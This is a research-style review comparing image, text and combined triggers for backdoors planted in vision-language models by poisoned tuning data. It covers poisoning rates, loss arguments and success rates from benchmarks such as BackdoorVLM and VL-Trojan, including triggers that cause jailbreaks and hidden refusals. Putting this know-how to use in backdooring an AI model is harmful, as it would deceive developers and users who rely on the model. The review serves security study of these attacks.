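# Image, text and combined triggers in backdoored vision-language models

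## How a backdoor enters a vision-language model, and how it is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text, usually a question or an instruction, and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. A backdoor in a VLM is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its owner expects. Developers tune these models on large collections of examples, and an attacker can create a backdoor by slipping altered examples into the collection.

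A VLM takes both images and text, so the trigger can be in the image, the text, or both, and the choice seems to matter a good deal. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Under the Skin* that planting a backdoor on the image side is considerably harder than on the text side. Testing that claim requires knowing where the two inputs are combined inside the model and exactly what a success rate measures.

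### From the image to the answer

The simplest design to follow is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, assembled largely from existing parts. A vision encoder (theirs was CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions) cuts the image into small square patches and turns them into feature vectors. A language model cannot use those vectors as they are, so a projector maps them into its input space. In the first LLaVA the projector was a single matrix $W$:

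$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is the encoder and $Z_v$ is the features it extracts. The result, $H_v$, is a sequence of vectors with the same dimension as the word vectors. The language backbone, a large language model, takes $H_v$ and the instruction as one input sequence and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Later models keep this design but change its components. LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), replaces the matrix with a two-layer network and the encoder with one that takes 336-pixel images. With 14-pixel patches, one picture becomes 576 vectors. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes a projector that first merges each group of four neighbouring patches, so the same picture would become 144 vectors. A short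 question, by comparison, is perhaps a dozen tokens. These two models will come up often because *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark from Fudan University, Singapore Management University and the University of Melbourne, uses them to compare trigger types.

After the projector, the same language model layers process both image vectors and word vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors of Qwen2.5-VL as entering the context just as any token's embedding does. Wang and colleagues write that the language model receives the joined sequence with no distinction between modalities. That is slightly too strong for Qwen2.5-VL, because its position scheme gives image vectors separate row and column numbers but gives a word only its place in the sequence.

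*VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) attacked OpenFlamingo, a VLM in which the image enters through extra attention layers. Tuning OpenFlamingo trains only the connecting modules and leaves the encoder and language model fixed. Results on it therefore may not carry over to LLaVA, where tuning changes the language model itself.

### What the tuning objective does with a poisoned example

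Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, called visual instruction tuning, they fine-tuned the projector and the language backbone on triplets of image, instruction and response, and kept the vision encoder frozen, meaning that its weights did not change. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats LLaVA as the minimal template for this family but describes only a subset of the language model's weights as changing, whereas the original LLaVA updated the whole language model. Qwen2.5-VL's developers also froze their vision encoder for instruction tuning, after training it earlier.

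For an image $I$, an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the model assigns the response a probability

$$p(y \mid x, I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I)$$

and tuning minimises the average of $-\log p(y \mid x, I)$ over the dataset, the negative log-likelihood. Only the tokens of the response count towards this loss. The image and the instruction are conditions, and the model never has to predict them. So a trigger, wherever it sits, affects training only by making the response easier to predict.

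Now let the dataset hold $N$ clean triplets and $M$ poisoned ones, each of which carries the trigger and the attacker's response. The developer pools them without knowing it and runs the usual code. The average loss splits into two parts:

$$L = \frac{N}{N+M}\,L_{\text{clean}} + \frac{M}{N+M}\,L_{\text{poisoned}}$$

Liang and colleagues write the training objective as a single loss over the combined clean and poisoned data. *BackdoorVLM* writes it as two terms, with a multiplier λ on the poisoned one, and sets λ to 1 for an attacker who cannot control the training process. That value is correct if the terms are sums over examples. If they are averages, λ should be $M/N$, where $M$ is the number of poisoned examples and $N$ the number of clean ones.

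A poisoning ratio $M/N$ of one hundredth, such as 200 poisoned triplets beside 20,000 clean ones, can be enough to install a backdoor. Suppose the attacker's response is a stock refusal. A model that ignores the trigger can do no better than give that refusal a probability of about 1% on every input. Its loss on each poisoned triplet is then $-\ln(0.0099)$, or about 4.6, from the decision to refuse alone. A model that refuses when the trigger is present, and otherwise answers, has almost no such loss on either part of the data. No clean triplet contains the trigger, so training on the clean data does not counteract this behaviour. Because the 200 poisoned triplets have different images and questions, the trigger is the easiest shared feature for the model to learn. The model therefore learns to refuse when the trigger is present, even though the training script is unmodified.

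This idealised calculation assumes that the clean data contain no such refusals. It shows that a model with the backdoor has a lower loss, but doesn't guarantee that tuning will find the backdoor. That depends on how strongly the trigger affects the vectors that reach the trainable parts of the model, and a small change to a picture may barely change the output of a frozen vision encoder.

### Where the trigger sits

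Suppose a user gives a model a holiday photograph of a street and asks, "What colour is the bus?" A text trigger changes only the question, by adding an odd word such as "BadMagic", one of the words used in *BackdoorVLM*. An image trigger changes only the photograph, for example by laying a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole scene. A combined trigger puts a cue in each, for instance the odd word in the question and a small patch of visual noise in the photograph.

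Triggers of each type vary widely. A text trigger may be a whole sentence that would pass for ordinary chat, and an image trigger may be an entire picture that replaces the user's own. A comparison of image triggers with text triggers therefore always compares particular examples, and a badly chosen patch can make image triggers in general look weak.

### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can only contribute data. *CBV* (2026) assumes an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset on a public repository and knows nothing about the victim model's architecture, parameters or training procedure. Liang and colleagues assume a slightly stronger attacker, who also cannot control the tuning but has the vision encoder's weights and can tailor an image trigger to that encoder.

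Such an attacker has opportunities to poison training data. *ProjLens* (2026) notes that providers often rely on web crawling or third-party labelling to get enough data. LLaVA-1.5 used only public data, with about 665,000 examples in the tuning stage. Qwen2.5-VL's tuning set has about two million entries, with queries drawn mainly from open-source repositories. The Qwen Team filtered this set for quality, first with rules against repetitive or broken entries and then with models that scored answers for correctness and relevance. These filters would probably also catch some poisoned examples, especially those where the attacker's response has nothing to do with the picture.

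A stronger attacker trains the model and delivers it already compromised. This attacker can choose the multiplier λ and redesign the loss. The VLOOD attack, for example, uses two purpose-built loss functions and shifts the balance between clean and poisoned samples during training, according to *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025). An attacker who controls training does not always need the victim's data. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), the attacker never sees the downstream task's data and uses only 3,000 image-text pairs from elsewhere.

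The comparison of trigger types mainly concerns attackers who can only contribute training data. These attackers leave the loss and the training procedure unchanged, so researchers can vary the trigger and hold the rest constant. If each attack uses its own loss function, a difference in success may come from the loss as easily as from the trigger.

### What the attacker wants

Most of the results that follow use five goals from *BackdoorVLM*. Its own names for them stand in brackets.

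| Goal | Behaviour when the trigger is present | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal (targeted refusal) | Declines an ordinary request with a set sentence | The output matches the sentence exactly |
| Appended phrase (malicious injection) | Answers normally, then adds the attacker's phrase | The output ends with exactly that phrase |
| Jailbreak | Goes along with a harmful request | The response opens with a set phrase of agreement |
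| Concept swap (concept substitution) | Calls one thing by another's name, here a car a banana | "Banana" stands where "car" should |
| Picture swap (perceptual hijack) | Describes a different picture from the one shown, here the Mona Lisa | The response names the main subject of that other picture |

The tests are not equally strict. A model is very unlikely to produce the fixed refusal word for word by accident. The jailbreak test checks only how the response begins, so a reply that opens agreeably but contains nothing dangerous still passes. The concept swap is more delicate than the others because it requires a single wrong noun inside an otherwise sensible answer about a car. A 70% rate on the concept swap is therefore not directly comparable to a 100% rate on the fixed refusal, and it is safer to compare triggers within a goal than across goals.

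### Success rates and ordinary performance

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the attacker's behaviour appears. It means little unless it is compared with the same rate on untriggered inputs. When the behaviour is a fixed refusal, the untriggered rate is practically zero, but for jailbreaks it can be much higher. Before any tuning by the benchmark's team, LLaVA-1.5 already met the jailbreak test on 35.6% of harmful requests, and Qwen2.5-VL on 7.5%. A triggered ASR of 35% on LLaVA-1.5 would therefore be no evidence of a backdoor. The benchmark's jailbreak data also include harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that tuning can lower the untriggered rate while raising the triggered one.

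A combined trigger needs three measurements of attack success rate (ASR): with both halves present, with only the text half (text-only ASR), and with only the image half (image-only ASR). If the backdoor fires only when both halves are present, the ASR is high with both and close to zero with either one alone. If the text-only ASR is as high as the ASR with both, and the image-only ASR is near zero, the attacker has in effect planted a text trigger. The ASR with both halves is high in either case, so the single-half tests are needed to distinguish them.

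Clean utility is the model's ordinary performance on inputs without a trigger. An attacker wants to preserve it, since a developer who sees the model get worse may look for the cause. *BackdoorVLM* measures it with CIDEr, a score for how closely captions agree with human ones, and with accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images. Its baseline is the original model before any fine-tuning, so changes in the scores can reflect both the fine-tuning and the poison. Qwen2.5-VL's CIDEr score rises from 37.6 to around 138 after poisoned tuning, presumably because the model has picked up the style of the reference captions. *BackdoorVLM* warns that the score is sensitive to response format. Question-answering accuracy falls from 83.1 to about 81.7, but some or all of that loss may come from the extra tuning rather than the poison. A model tuned on only the same 20,000 clean examples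 would have been a better baseline.

### Poisoning rate and poison count

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is their share of the tuning data. The benchmark's standard setting combines 200 poisoned examples with 20,000 clean ones, a rate of 200/20,200, or 0.99%, usually rounded to 1%. Training makes two passes through the data in batches of 128, so each poisoned example is used twice, and an average batch contains slightly more than one.

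Neither the poisoning rate nor the number of poisoned samples is enough alone. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a poisoning rate of 10%, which amounts to only 50 poisoned samples beside 450 clean ones. The 200 examples that make up 1% of the benchmark's data would be about 0.03% of a set the size of LLaVA-1.5's, where an attacker would need some 6,700 to reach 1%. Liang and colleagues lead with a count of 116 poisoned samples, and a reader needs the size of the tuning set to know how diluted the poison was.

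*BackdoorVLM* counts an example as poisoned only if it carries the full trigger and the attacker's response. In one of its experiments with combined triggers, each poisoned example comes with two single-trigger negatives, which are copies that carry only one half of the trigger and keep the normal response. The attacker has to get 600 examples into the dataset, but the stated poisoning rate is still 1% because the negatives aren't counted.

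## Side-by-side tests of the three trigger types

The oldest direct comparison, *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021), predates instruction-tuned VLMs. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues planted backdoors in visual question-answering networks, which take a picture and a question and return a short answer. The attacker wanted one fixed answer, such as "wallet", to any question about any picture. They also published TrojVQA, a collection of 840 clean and backdoored models that combine ten question-answering networks with four object detectors.

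An object detector draws boxes around the things it recognises in a picture and labels them. In these models it does the job of a VLM's vision encoder. The question-answering network's only information about the picture is the features of 36 boxes. The detector was already trained and stayed frozen, so the attacker could not train it to detect a trigger.

Walmer and colleagues trained 120 models for each of three single triggers, poisoning 1% of the training data. One word at the start of the question gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% in every model. A square of plain colour in the middle of the picture gave an average ASR of 58.6%. A square of the same size, with a pattern optimised to make the detector report a chosen object at that spot, averaged 89.0%.

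The results for the plain square varied by about 27 points either way, compared with 10 for the optimised square and zero for the word. Most of that variation seems to come from the choice of colour, detector and network, because chance has little effect. When the team fixed all three and trained eight times from different random starting points, two standard deviations across the runs came to about one point at most. In those runs, the plain square scored 61.2%, an optimised square that the detector labelled as purple flowers scored 97.3%, and the word scored 100%.

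In the controlled test, replacing the plain square with an optimised one closed 36 of the 39 points between the plain square and the word, so most of the word's advantage came from the plain square being a poor trigger. The detector often drew no box around the plain square or labelled it inconsistently. It sometimes labelled a blue square as a blue sign and a magenta one as a lit screen. A network that never receives a stable feature for the trigger cannot learn to respond to it. The optimised square solves this problem, but an attacker needs the detector's weights to make one and does not need them to use the word.

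TrojVQA also tests combined triggers, which pair a trigger word with an image patch. Their attack success rate averaged 77.2% with a plain square patch and 91.8% with an optimised one. Both figures are below the 100% for the word-only trigger because the training data for combined triggers included examples with just one trigger and the correct answer, so that the word alone would have no effect.

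### Twelve attacks on two models

*BackdoorVLM* (November 2025) extended the comparison to models that write free text. It tests twelve attacks across the five goals described earlier, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The main comparison uses the standard 1% poisoning rate and keeps the vision encoder frozen, as in LLaVA's instruction tuning.

Three of the attacks use text triggers. One inserts a single rare word, one scatters four rare words through the instruction, and one adds a sentence about having watched a 3D film.

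The five image attacks differ much more from one another:

- a 30-by-30-pixel square of visual noise, pasted at a random place
- a picture of Hello Kitty, laid faintly over the whole photograph
- a faint wave pattern across the whole photograph
- a fixed picture that replaces the photograph altogether
- Shadowcast, which has no visible trigger and subtly alters pictures of one thing so that an encoder represents them like pictures of another

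The other four attacks use combined triggers. The simplest uses the rare word and the noise square together, unchanged. Dual-Key is the attack from TrojVQA, but with its square optimised against CLIP instead of an object detector. VL-Trojan, first built for OpenFlamingo, also optimises its square. MABA puts symbols around words according to their part of speech and blends a pattern into the most important regions of the picture.

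Some attacks cannot be used for every goal. A trigger that replaces the whole photograph leaves no car for the model to mislabel as a banana, so the benchmark includes this attack for only three goals. Shadowcast suits only the concept swap, and Dual-Key suits only the concept swap and the picture swap. For Qwen2.5-VL, this leaves 51 of the 60 possible pairings of attack and goal.

### Results at a 1% poisoning rate

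The table shows the ASR (%) with the trigger present. Where a row covers several triggers, it shows the range from the weakest to the strongest.

| Trigger | Model | Fixed refusal | Appended phrase | Jailbreak | Concept swap | Picture swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (three triggers) | both | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 | 18–78 | near 100 |
| Noise square | Qwen2.5-VL | 5.2 | 0.0 | 37.2 | 19.9 | 3.0 |
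| Wave pattern | Qwen2.5-VL | 14.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 | 23.4 | 4.5 |
| Hello Kitty overlay | Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3 | 29.9 | 69.0 | 36.3 | 72.2 |
| Replacement picture | Qwen2.5-VL | 94.9 | – | 100.0 | – | 79.1 |
| Combined (four triggers) | LLaVA-1.5 | 100.0 | 99.1–99.9 | 99.9 | 36.4–77.5 | 98.4–99.1 |
| Combined (four triggers) | Qwen2.5-VL | 99.8–100.0 | 99.9–100.0 | 99.6–100.0 | 26.5–55.9 | 96.2–98.5 |

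On LLaVA-1.5, the noise square and the wave pattern scored between 0% and 32.3% across the five goals, while the overlay and the replacement picture scored up to 99.9%. Shadowcast scored zero on Qwen2.5-VL. That result is weak evidence about image triggers in general, because Shadowcast is designed to confuse similar things, and a car and a banana are a hard pair for it.

Text triggers were near-perfect on four of the goals but scored anywhere from 18% to 78% on the concept swap, although the benchmark paper describes them as near-perfect across all goals and both models. The lowest score came from the added sentence on Qwen2.5-VL. The model called a car a banana 18.2% of the time with the sentence in the instruction and 8.1% without it. The noise square did about as well, at 19.9% with the trigger and 7.9% without it. The Hello Kitty overlay, an image trigger, clearly outperformed both,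 at 36.3% and 1.8%, but it is a large change to the input because it puts a faint cartoon across the whole photograph.

It is unclear why the swap is so hard. The model has to write "banana" at the one place where the picture most strongly supports "car", and that place varies between answers, whereas a fixed refusal always begins with the same words. It seems plausible that 200 examples are too few to teach the swap, whichever input carries the trigger.

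### What the untriggered rates add

The rates without a trigger help to show how well a model has learned its trigger. In the jailbreak data, let $q$ be the share of harmful requests that carry the trigger; the rest are paired with refusals. A model that cannot detect the trigger minimises its loss by agreeing to every harmful request with probability $q$. With equal numbers of triggered and untriggered requests, $q$ would be one half. The corresponding share for the fixed refusal is only about 1%.

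A weak trigger should therefore leave the jailbreak model agreeing too often without the trigger and too seldom with it. Qwen2.5-VL shows this pattern:

| Trigger on Qwen2.5-VL | Jailbreak ASR without trigger | With trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise square | 15.4 | 37.2 | 21.8 |
| Wave pattern | 13.3 | 34.6 | 21.3 |
| Hello Kitty overlay | 5.6 | 69.0 | 63.4 |
| Rare word with noise square | 1.7 | 99.6 | 97.9 |
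| Replacement picture | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Over a third of the noise square's 37.2% would occur without a trigger. On LLaVA-1.5, the square's 32.3% is no sign of a backdoor, since the untuned model scored 35.6% without a trigger.

The same subtraction changes the comparison for the concept swap. On Qwen2.5-VL, the overlay raises the rate by 34.5 points and the rare word with the noise square raises it by 35.8, so the two triggers are nearly equal. VL-Trojan and MABA raise it more, by 54 and 50 points.

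### Which image triggers work

The benchmark's team calls image triggers less stable and more dependent on the model, and the results support this. The team says the overlay and the replacement picture succeed because they change a large area, while the wave pattern fails because the models are robust to patterns of that kind. But the wave pattern also covers the whole photograph, and it scored about as badly as the small square, so area alone cannot explain the difference between triggers. The explanation about robustness only restates the result.

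Perhaps a trigger's success depends on whether the frozen encoder turns it into a strong feature that stays the same from picture to picture. Training an encoder to match images with captions favours features for a cartoon cat far more than features for faint waves. The TrojVQA results fit this explanation, since the squares that worked best were those that made the detector report a definite object. Showing an object was not enough, however, because when Walmer and colleagues made the image half of combined triggers from small crops of real photographs showing the same kinds of object, these often did worse than plain colour.

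The benchmark's team also compared maps of the model's attention. Attention was concentrated on the noise square but spread out with the overlay, and the team suggests that the backdoor can fire after the model has detected only part of the pattern. That would help explain the overlay's higher score, but the maps cover only two photographs.

The table shows the models after two passes through the data. When the team trained for up to five passes, still at 1% poisoning, the noise square's ASR rose quickly over the first few passes on goals that concern only the wording of the answer, but it remained unreliable on goals that depend on what the picture shows. The rare word combined with the noise square reached nearly 100% on almost every goal after a single pass. The square's poor results are therefore partly due to slow learning, but training longer has a drawback for the attacker, because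 heavy training also lowered clean utility.

### Combined triggers beside text alone

Of the 34 results for the four combined triggers across the two models, 26 are 96.2% or higher. The other eight, all concept swaps, are at most 77.5%. Text triggers alone show the same pattern, so adding the image trigger does not visibly raise success on the four easier goals, where there was hardly any room to improve.

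The combination of a rare word and a noise square allows the cleanest comparison in the benchmark, because each half is also tested as a separate trigger. On Qwen2.5-VL, adding the word to the square raised the rate of fixed refusals from 5.2% to 100%, appended phrases from zero to 99.9% and picture swaps from 3.0% to 98.5%. The benchmark's tests with one half at a time suggest that the word accounts for nearly all of the pair's effect.

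These differences don't show up in ordinary performance. On Qwen2.5-VL, question-answering accuracy stayed between 81.5% and 81.8% for every image and combined trigger, and was about 81.7% with text triggers. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 76.7% before tuning to about 75.2% with text triggers. In TrojVQA's controlled test, accuracy was between 60.6% and 60.7% with the three single triggers, against 60.75% for clean models. A failed image backdoor and a successful text backdoor would look alike to a developer who checked only these scores.

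*BackdoorVLM* reports one result per setting, without error bars, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs. The eight-run trials of Walmer and colleagues give a rough idea. For combined triggers with plain squares, two standard deviations ranged from 3 to 7 points, depending on the colour. If VLMs vary by a similar amount, chance could easily explain the gap between 18.2% for the added sentence and 19.9% for the noise square, but not a gap such as 5% against 100%.

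### Are the triggers equally strong?

A rare word, a 30-pixel square and a replaced photograph change the input in very different ways. A test of whether VLMs learn text triggers more readily than image triggers would ideally compare triggers of equal strength, but it isn't obvious what equal strength means across text and images.

One possible explanation is the share of the input that the trigger takes up. On LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel input, a 30-pixel square covers 0.8% of the area and touches between 9 and 16 of the 576 patches. A rare word may take up two or three tokens in a question of about a dozen, a much larger share of the question than the square's share of the image. The overlay and the wave pattern take up a larger share still, since they change all 576 patch vectors, but only the overlay works tolerably well.

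Another possible explanation is consistency. The rare word produces the same tokens each time, whereas the noise square lands in a different place in each picture, which changes both how the patch grid divides it and what background surrounds it. Walmer and colleagues found that moving a plain square from the centre to random positions in their combined triggers lowered the ASR from 78.5% to 71.4%, while an optimised square stayed above 98% either way. The replacement picture is as consistent as a word, because the encoder receives exactly the same image on every triggered input, and it is the most successful image trigger on Qwen2.5-VL. An image trigger can therefore work at 1% poisoning when the signal is large and constant, although the attacker has to discard the user's photograph to achieve this.

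Trigger size also affects an attack's success. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* reports on TrojVLM, an attack that places a small square in the picture. Squares of 5 and 10 pixels were less successful than larger ones. A 20-pixel square worked in black, white, red and three strengths of noise, although it covered less than 0.8% of the picture. A 30-pixel square covers almost exactly the same share of LLaVA-1.5's input. A square of that relative size can therefore work as a trigger, so the benchmark's poor result must be partly due to its other conditions. For example, TrojVLM used different models and training, and its colour and noise tests kept the square in the upper left corner.

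The choice of triggers also favours text. The benchmark's one-word and four-word triggers are made up of words that rarely occur in ordinary questions. For TrojVQA, Walmer and colleagues excluded the hundred most common opening words when choosing their triggers. These choices make sense for an attacker, but they mean that nearly all the text triggers were selected to be distinctive. The equivalent image trigger is a square optimised against the encoder. *BackdoorVLM* uses such squares only in combination with a text trigger, in Dual-Key and VL-Trojan. It leaves out the small image trigger that had reached 97.3% in the older networks.

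A fairer test would vary the strength of both kinds of trigger and compare the resulting curves. Walmer and colleagues varied only the image trigger, using squares from 5% to 20% of the picture's shorter side, again as part of combined triggers. Larger squares generally worked better, and the optimised square was already close to its maximum effectiveness at 10%. Neither they nor the benchmark's team weakened a text trigger step by step, for example from a rare word to a common one. The 1% results therefore support only the narrower claim that the text triggers requiring the least effort from an attacker do far better than the image triggers requiring the least effort. It is still unknown whether the best text trigger also beats the best small image trigger in a VLM.

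### Later work on other models

*Not All Tokens Are Equal* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for removing backdoors, using attack implementations from *BackdoorVLM*. It applies six attacks, with image, text and combined triggers, to LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. Each attack is tested with two goals, the fixed refusal and the appended phrase, which makes 36 settings. Before any repair, the average ASR is 98.6%, which at first seems to contradict the earlier results.

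An average that high leaves little room for failed image triggers. The 36 settings fall short of 100% by about 50 points in total, so even if one setting accounted for the entire shortfall, its ASR would still be around 50%. In the benchmark's main comparison, the noise square had ASRs of only 5.2% and 0% on the same two goals on Qwen2.5-VL. A higher poisoning rate would explain the difference, and rerunning the benchmark at 5% sharply raised the ASR of its weak image triggers. Wei and colleagues also needed working backdoors to test a repair, and conditions in which every trigger succeeds suit that purpose but cannot be used to rank the triggers.

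There is no direct comparison of the three trigger types for newer model families. Wang and colleagues trained backdoors into 13 open models, including some from the InternVL and Gemma families, but used only text triggers.

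## How many poisoned examples each trigger needs

The 1% results all use 200 poisoned examples, so they don't show whether a model that failed to learn a trigger would have learned it with more. Experiments that vary the number of poisoned examples can test this, and they weaken the case that text triggers generally work better than image triggers. On LLaVA-1.5, most of the plain image triggers' disadvantage disappears with 1,000 poisoned examples. On OpenFlamingo, one image trigger works with the same number of poisoned examples at which a text trigger fails.

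### From 200 to 1,000 examples on LLaVA-1.5

*BackdoorVLM* repeats part of its comparison on LLaVA-1.5 with 1,000 poisoned examples alongside the same 20,000 clean ones. That is 4.8% of the 21,000 examples, which the paper rounds to 5%. The table gives the ASR (%) at both doses for three image triggers and at the lower dose for the one-word text trigger.

| Trigger | Poisoned examples | Fixed refusal | Appended phrase | Jailbreak | Concept swap | Picture swap |
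|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise square | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 17.1 | 0.6 |
| Noise square | 1,000 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 71.7 | 65.4 |
| Wave pattern | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 25.1 | 8.6 |
| Wave pattern | 1,000 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 92.3 |
| Hello Kitty overlay | 200 | 97.3 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 70.2 | 93.8 |
| Hello Kitty overlay | 1,000 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 77.8 | 98.1 |
| Rare word | 200 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 73.0 | 98.4 |

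On four of the five goals, the noise square with 1,000 poisoned examples does about as well as the rare word with 200. On the fifth, the picture swap, the square reaches only 65.4%, compared with 98.4% for the word. Much of the square's failure at 1% was therefore due to too few poisoned examples.

It is harder to tell how many more poisoned examples the square needs than the word. For the fixed refusal, the square needs between 200 and 1,000. The word needs at most 200, but the team did not test text triggers at lower doses, so the true figure could be far smaller. The published results are consistent with the square needing twice as many examples as the word (300 versus 150) or forty times as many (800 versus 20).

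With the extra examples, the two weak triggers improved in different ways. The square became nearly perfect on jailbreaks but stayed mediocre on the picture swap, and the wave pattern did the opposite. Some of the wave's 66.1% jailbreak rate is unrelated to the trigger, because the same model agreed to 16.3% of harmful requests without it. The square may do worse on the picture swap because, unlike the wave, which alters every patch, it leaves most of the photograph's patch vectors untouched. The model therefore still receives a good description of the picture it is supposed to ignore.

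At 5%, every image trigger reached an ASR of at least 97% on the two goals that only require a set sentence or phrase, but five of the fifteen results across all goals lie between 65% and 78%. The benchmark paper concludes that all the image triggers reach a consistently high ASR at 5%, which is true for those two goals but generous overall.

The noise square at 5% is also one of the few settings for which the benchmark gives two sets of results. In the second set, which comes from a comparison of training methods, the square scored 64.8% on the concept swap instead of 71.7%, and 59.5% on the picture swap instead of 65.4%. The other three results differed by less than 3 points. The team does not explain the differences. If the two sets come from separate runs with the same settings, a gap of 6 or 7 points between triggers on the harder goals is weak evidence that one trigger works better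 than another.

Poisoning more examples may harm the model's ordinary performance, which would limit how many an attacker can use. *CBV* describes a test on LLaVA-1.5 in which clean performance fell as the poisoning rate rose, and it uses 5% as a compromise. In the benchmark, the evidence for such a decline is mixed. Question-answering accuracy with the noise square fell from about 75.3% at 200 examples to about 74.3% at 1,000, but in the second set of results it was again about 75.3%. With the overlay, accuracy rose by a point at 1,000 examples. At 5%, then, any loss of ordinary performance is no larger than the unexplained variation between runs.

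### An image trigger that works where text fails

VL-Trojan, Liang and colleagues' combined attack on OpenFlamingo, gives the clearest evidence against a general text advantage. In the main experiments, they tuned the model on LADD, a dataset of image descriptions, with the encoder and language model frozen as usual. They report that 116 examples make up 0.5% of LADD, which implies about 23,200 examples in total. The attacker's response described the picture as a photo of a banana, and an attack succeeded if the model's output mentioned a banana.

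With 116 poisoned examples, ordinary image triggers did poorly on photographs from COCO, a standard captioning collection. A plain patch scored 37.3%, a blended overlay 30.7% and a wave pattern 0.9%, while VL-Trojan scored 99.8%.

VL-Trojan optimises both its image trigger and its text trigger. The image trigger is a patch, adjusted until the frozen encoder gave patched pictures features that were similar to one another and unlike those of ordinary pictures. The text trigger is a short string of characters, selected by an automated search to change the representation of the question as much as possible. Comparing these two triggers is therefore fairer than comparing a rare word with a square of random noise.

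The team then lowered the poisoning rate to 0.25%, or about 58 examples, and tested the parts separately on the 3-billion-parameter version of the model.

| Trigger at 0.25% | ASR on COCO (%) | ASR on Flickr-30K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Text trigger alone | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Optimised patch alone | 96.68 | 98.30 |
| Optimised patch with text trigger | 97.86 | 98.50 |

At this dose, the text trigger failed as completely as the plain patch, and adding it to the optimised patch raised the ASR by at most about one point. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because tuning cannot change OpenFlamingo's language model.

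Most of the optimised patch's success came from separating patched pictures from ordinary ones. A patch optimised only for this separation scored 89.0% on COCO, while one optimised only to make patched pictures resemble one another scored 16.6%. Giving patched pictures similar features helps an attacker little if ordinary pictures have those features too.

The text trigger failed with 58 poisoned examples, but it might work with more. In another experiment, the team used 116 examples and assumed that the attacker doesn't know which encoder the victim uses. Patches optimised for two of the wrong encoders had ASRs of only 1.1% and 0.7% by themselves. Adding a text trigger to each raised the ASR to 97.7% and 99.6%, so the text must have been responsible for most of the success. Doubling the number of examples from 58 to 116 may therefore have taken the text trigger from almost no effect to near-perfect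 success. However, the team did not test text alone with 116 examples, and the text triggers in this experiment also came from the wrong encoders, so they may not have been the same strings as those tested with 58.

VL-Trojan measures the attack success rate (ASR) at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 1%. At 0.1%, or 23 examples, its ASR was above 80%, while that of ordinary image triggers was close to zero. The ASR also depends on what the attacker wants the model to write, so 23 is not a general minimum. At the same poisoning rate, switching the target from a banana to another object, such as a turtle or a bicycle, changed the ASR. Longer target responses lowered it, in tests ranging from the single word "banana" to a six-word phrase about a ripe banana on a table.

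### Text triggers with very different needs

The paper that introduced MABA, one of the combined attacks in the benchmark, has a partly overlapping team and also uses OpenFlamingo and LADD. Siyuan Liang, Jiawei Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, tested six image attacks and several text attacks at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. The results for text triggers at 0.5%, or about 116 examples, are especially useful:

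| Text trigger at 0.5% | Length | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary characters | 6 characters | 4.8 |
| Ordinary characters | 12 characters | 54.4 |
| Short sentence | 12 characters | 51.3 |
| Rare symbols | 6 characters | over 99 |

Doubling the length of the first trigger made it about eleven times as successful with the same number of poisoned examples. A trigger of six rare symbols was more successful than either twelve-character trigger. With that number of examples, the best and worst text triggers differ as much as text and image triggers do in the benchmark, so a single figure for how many examples text triggers need would mean little.

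The team suggests that rare symbols work because they hardly ever occur in the training data. That is plausible, but the experiment does not test rarity alone. The symbols came from a method that fits the trigger to a particular model, and the ordinary characters did not, so some of the symbols' advantage may come from that fitting, much as an optimised patch does better than a plain one.

With 10% of the examples poisoned, which would be about 2,300, all six image attacks had an ASR above 76%. Most text attacks also had high success rates, but one that rewrites the question in a different style, without adding anything to it, was less successful. The team attributes this to how little the rewritten question differs from the original.

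More examples don't always help if the tuning data differ from what users later show the model. Siyuan Liang and colleagues used an image generator to convert the tuning pictures to an expressionist or realistic style, kept the poisoning rate at 5%, and tested on ordinary COCO photographs. The plain patch succeeded 7.7% of the time after tuning on the expressionist pictures and 14.3% after tuning on the realistic ones, while the blended overlay stayed above 98% with both. The patch kept a high ASR as long as converted pictures made up no more than 90% of the tuning set. In a similar test with reworded questions, text triggers made of special characters still worked well, but the trigger based on writing style did not.

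### Rates and counts side by side

Papers on backdoors usually report a poisoning rate, but their datasets vary in size by a factor of more than fifteen, so the number of poisoned examples is easier to compare. Dataset sizes marked "about" follow from the counts and percentages in the papers.

| Poisoned examples | Share of the tuning data | Study | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
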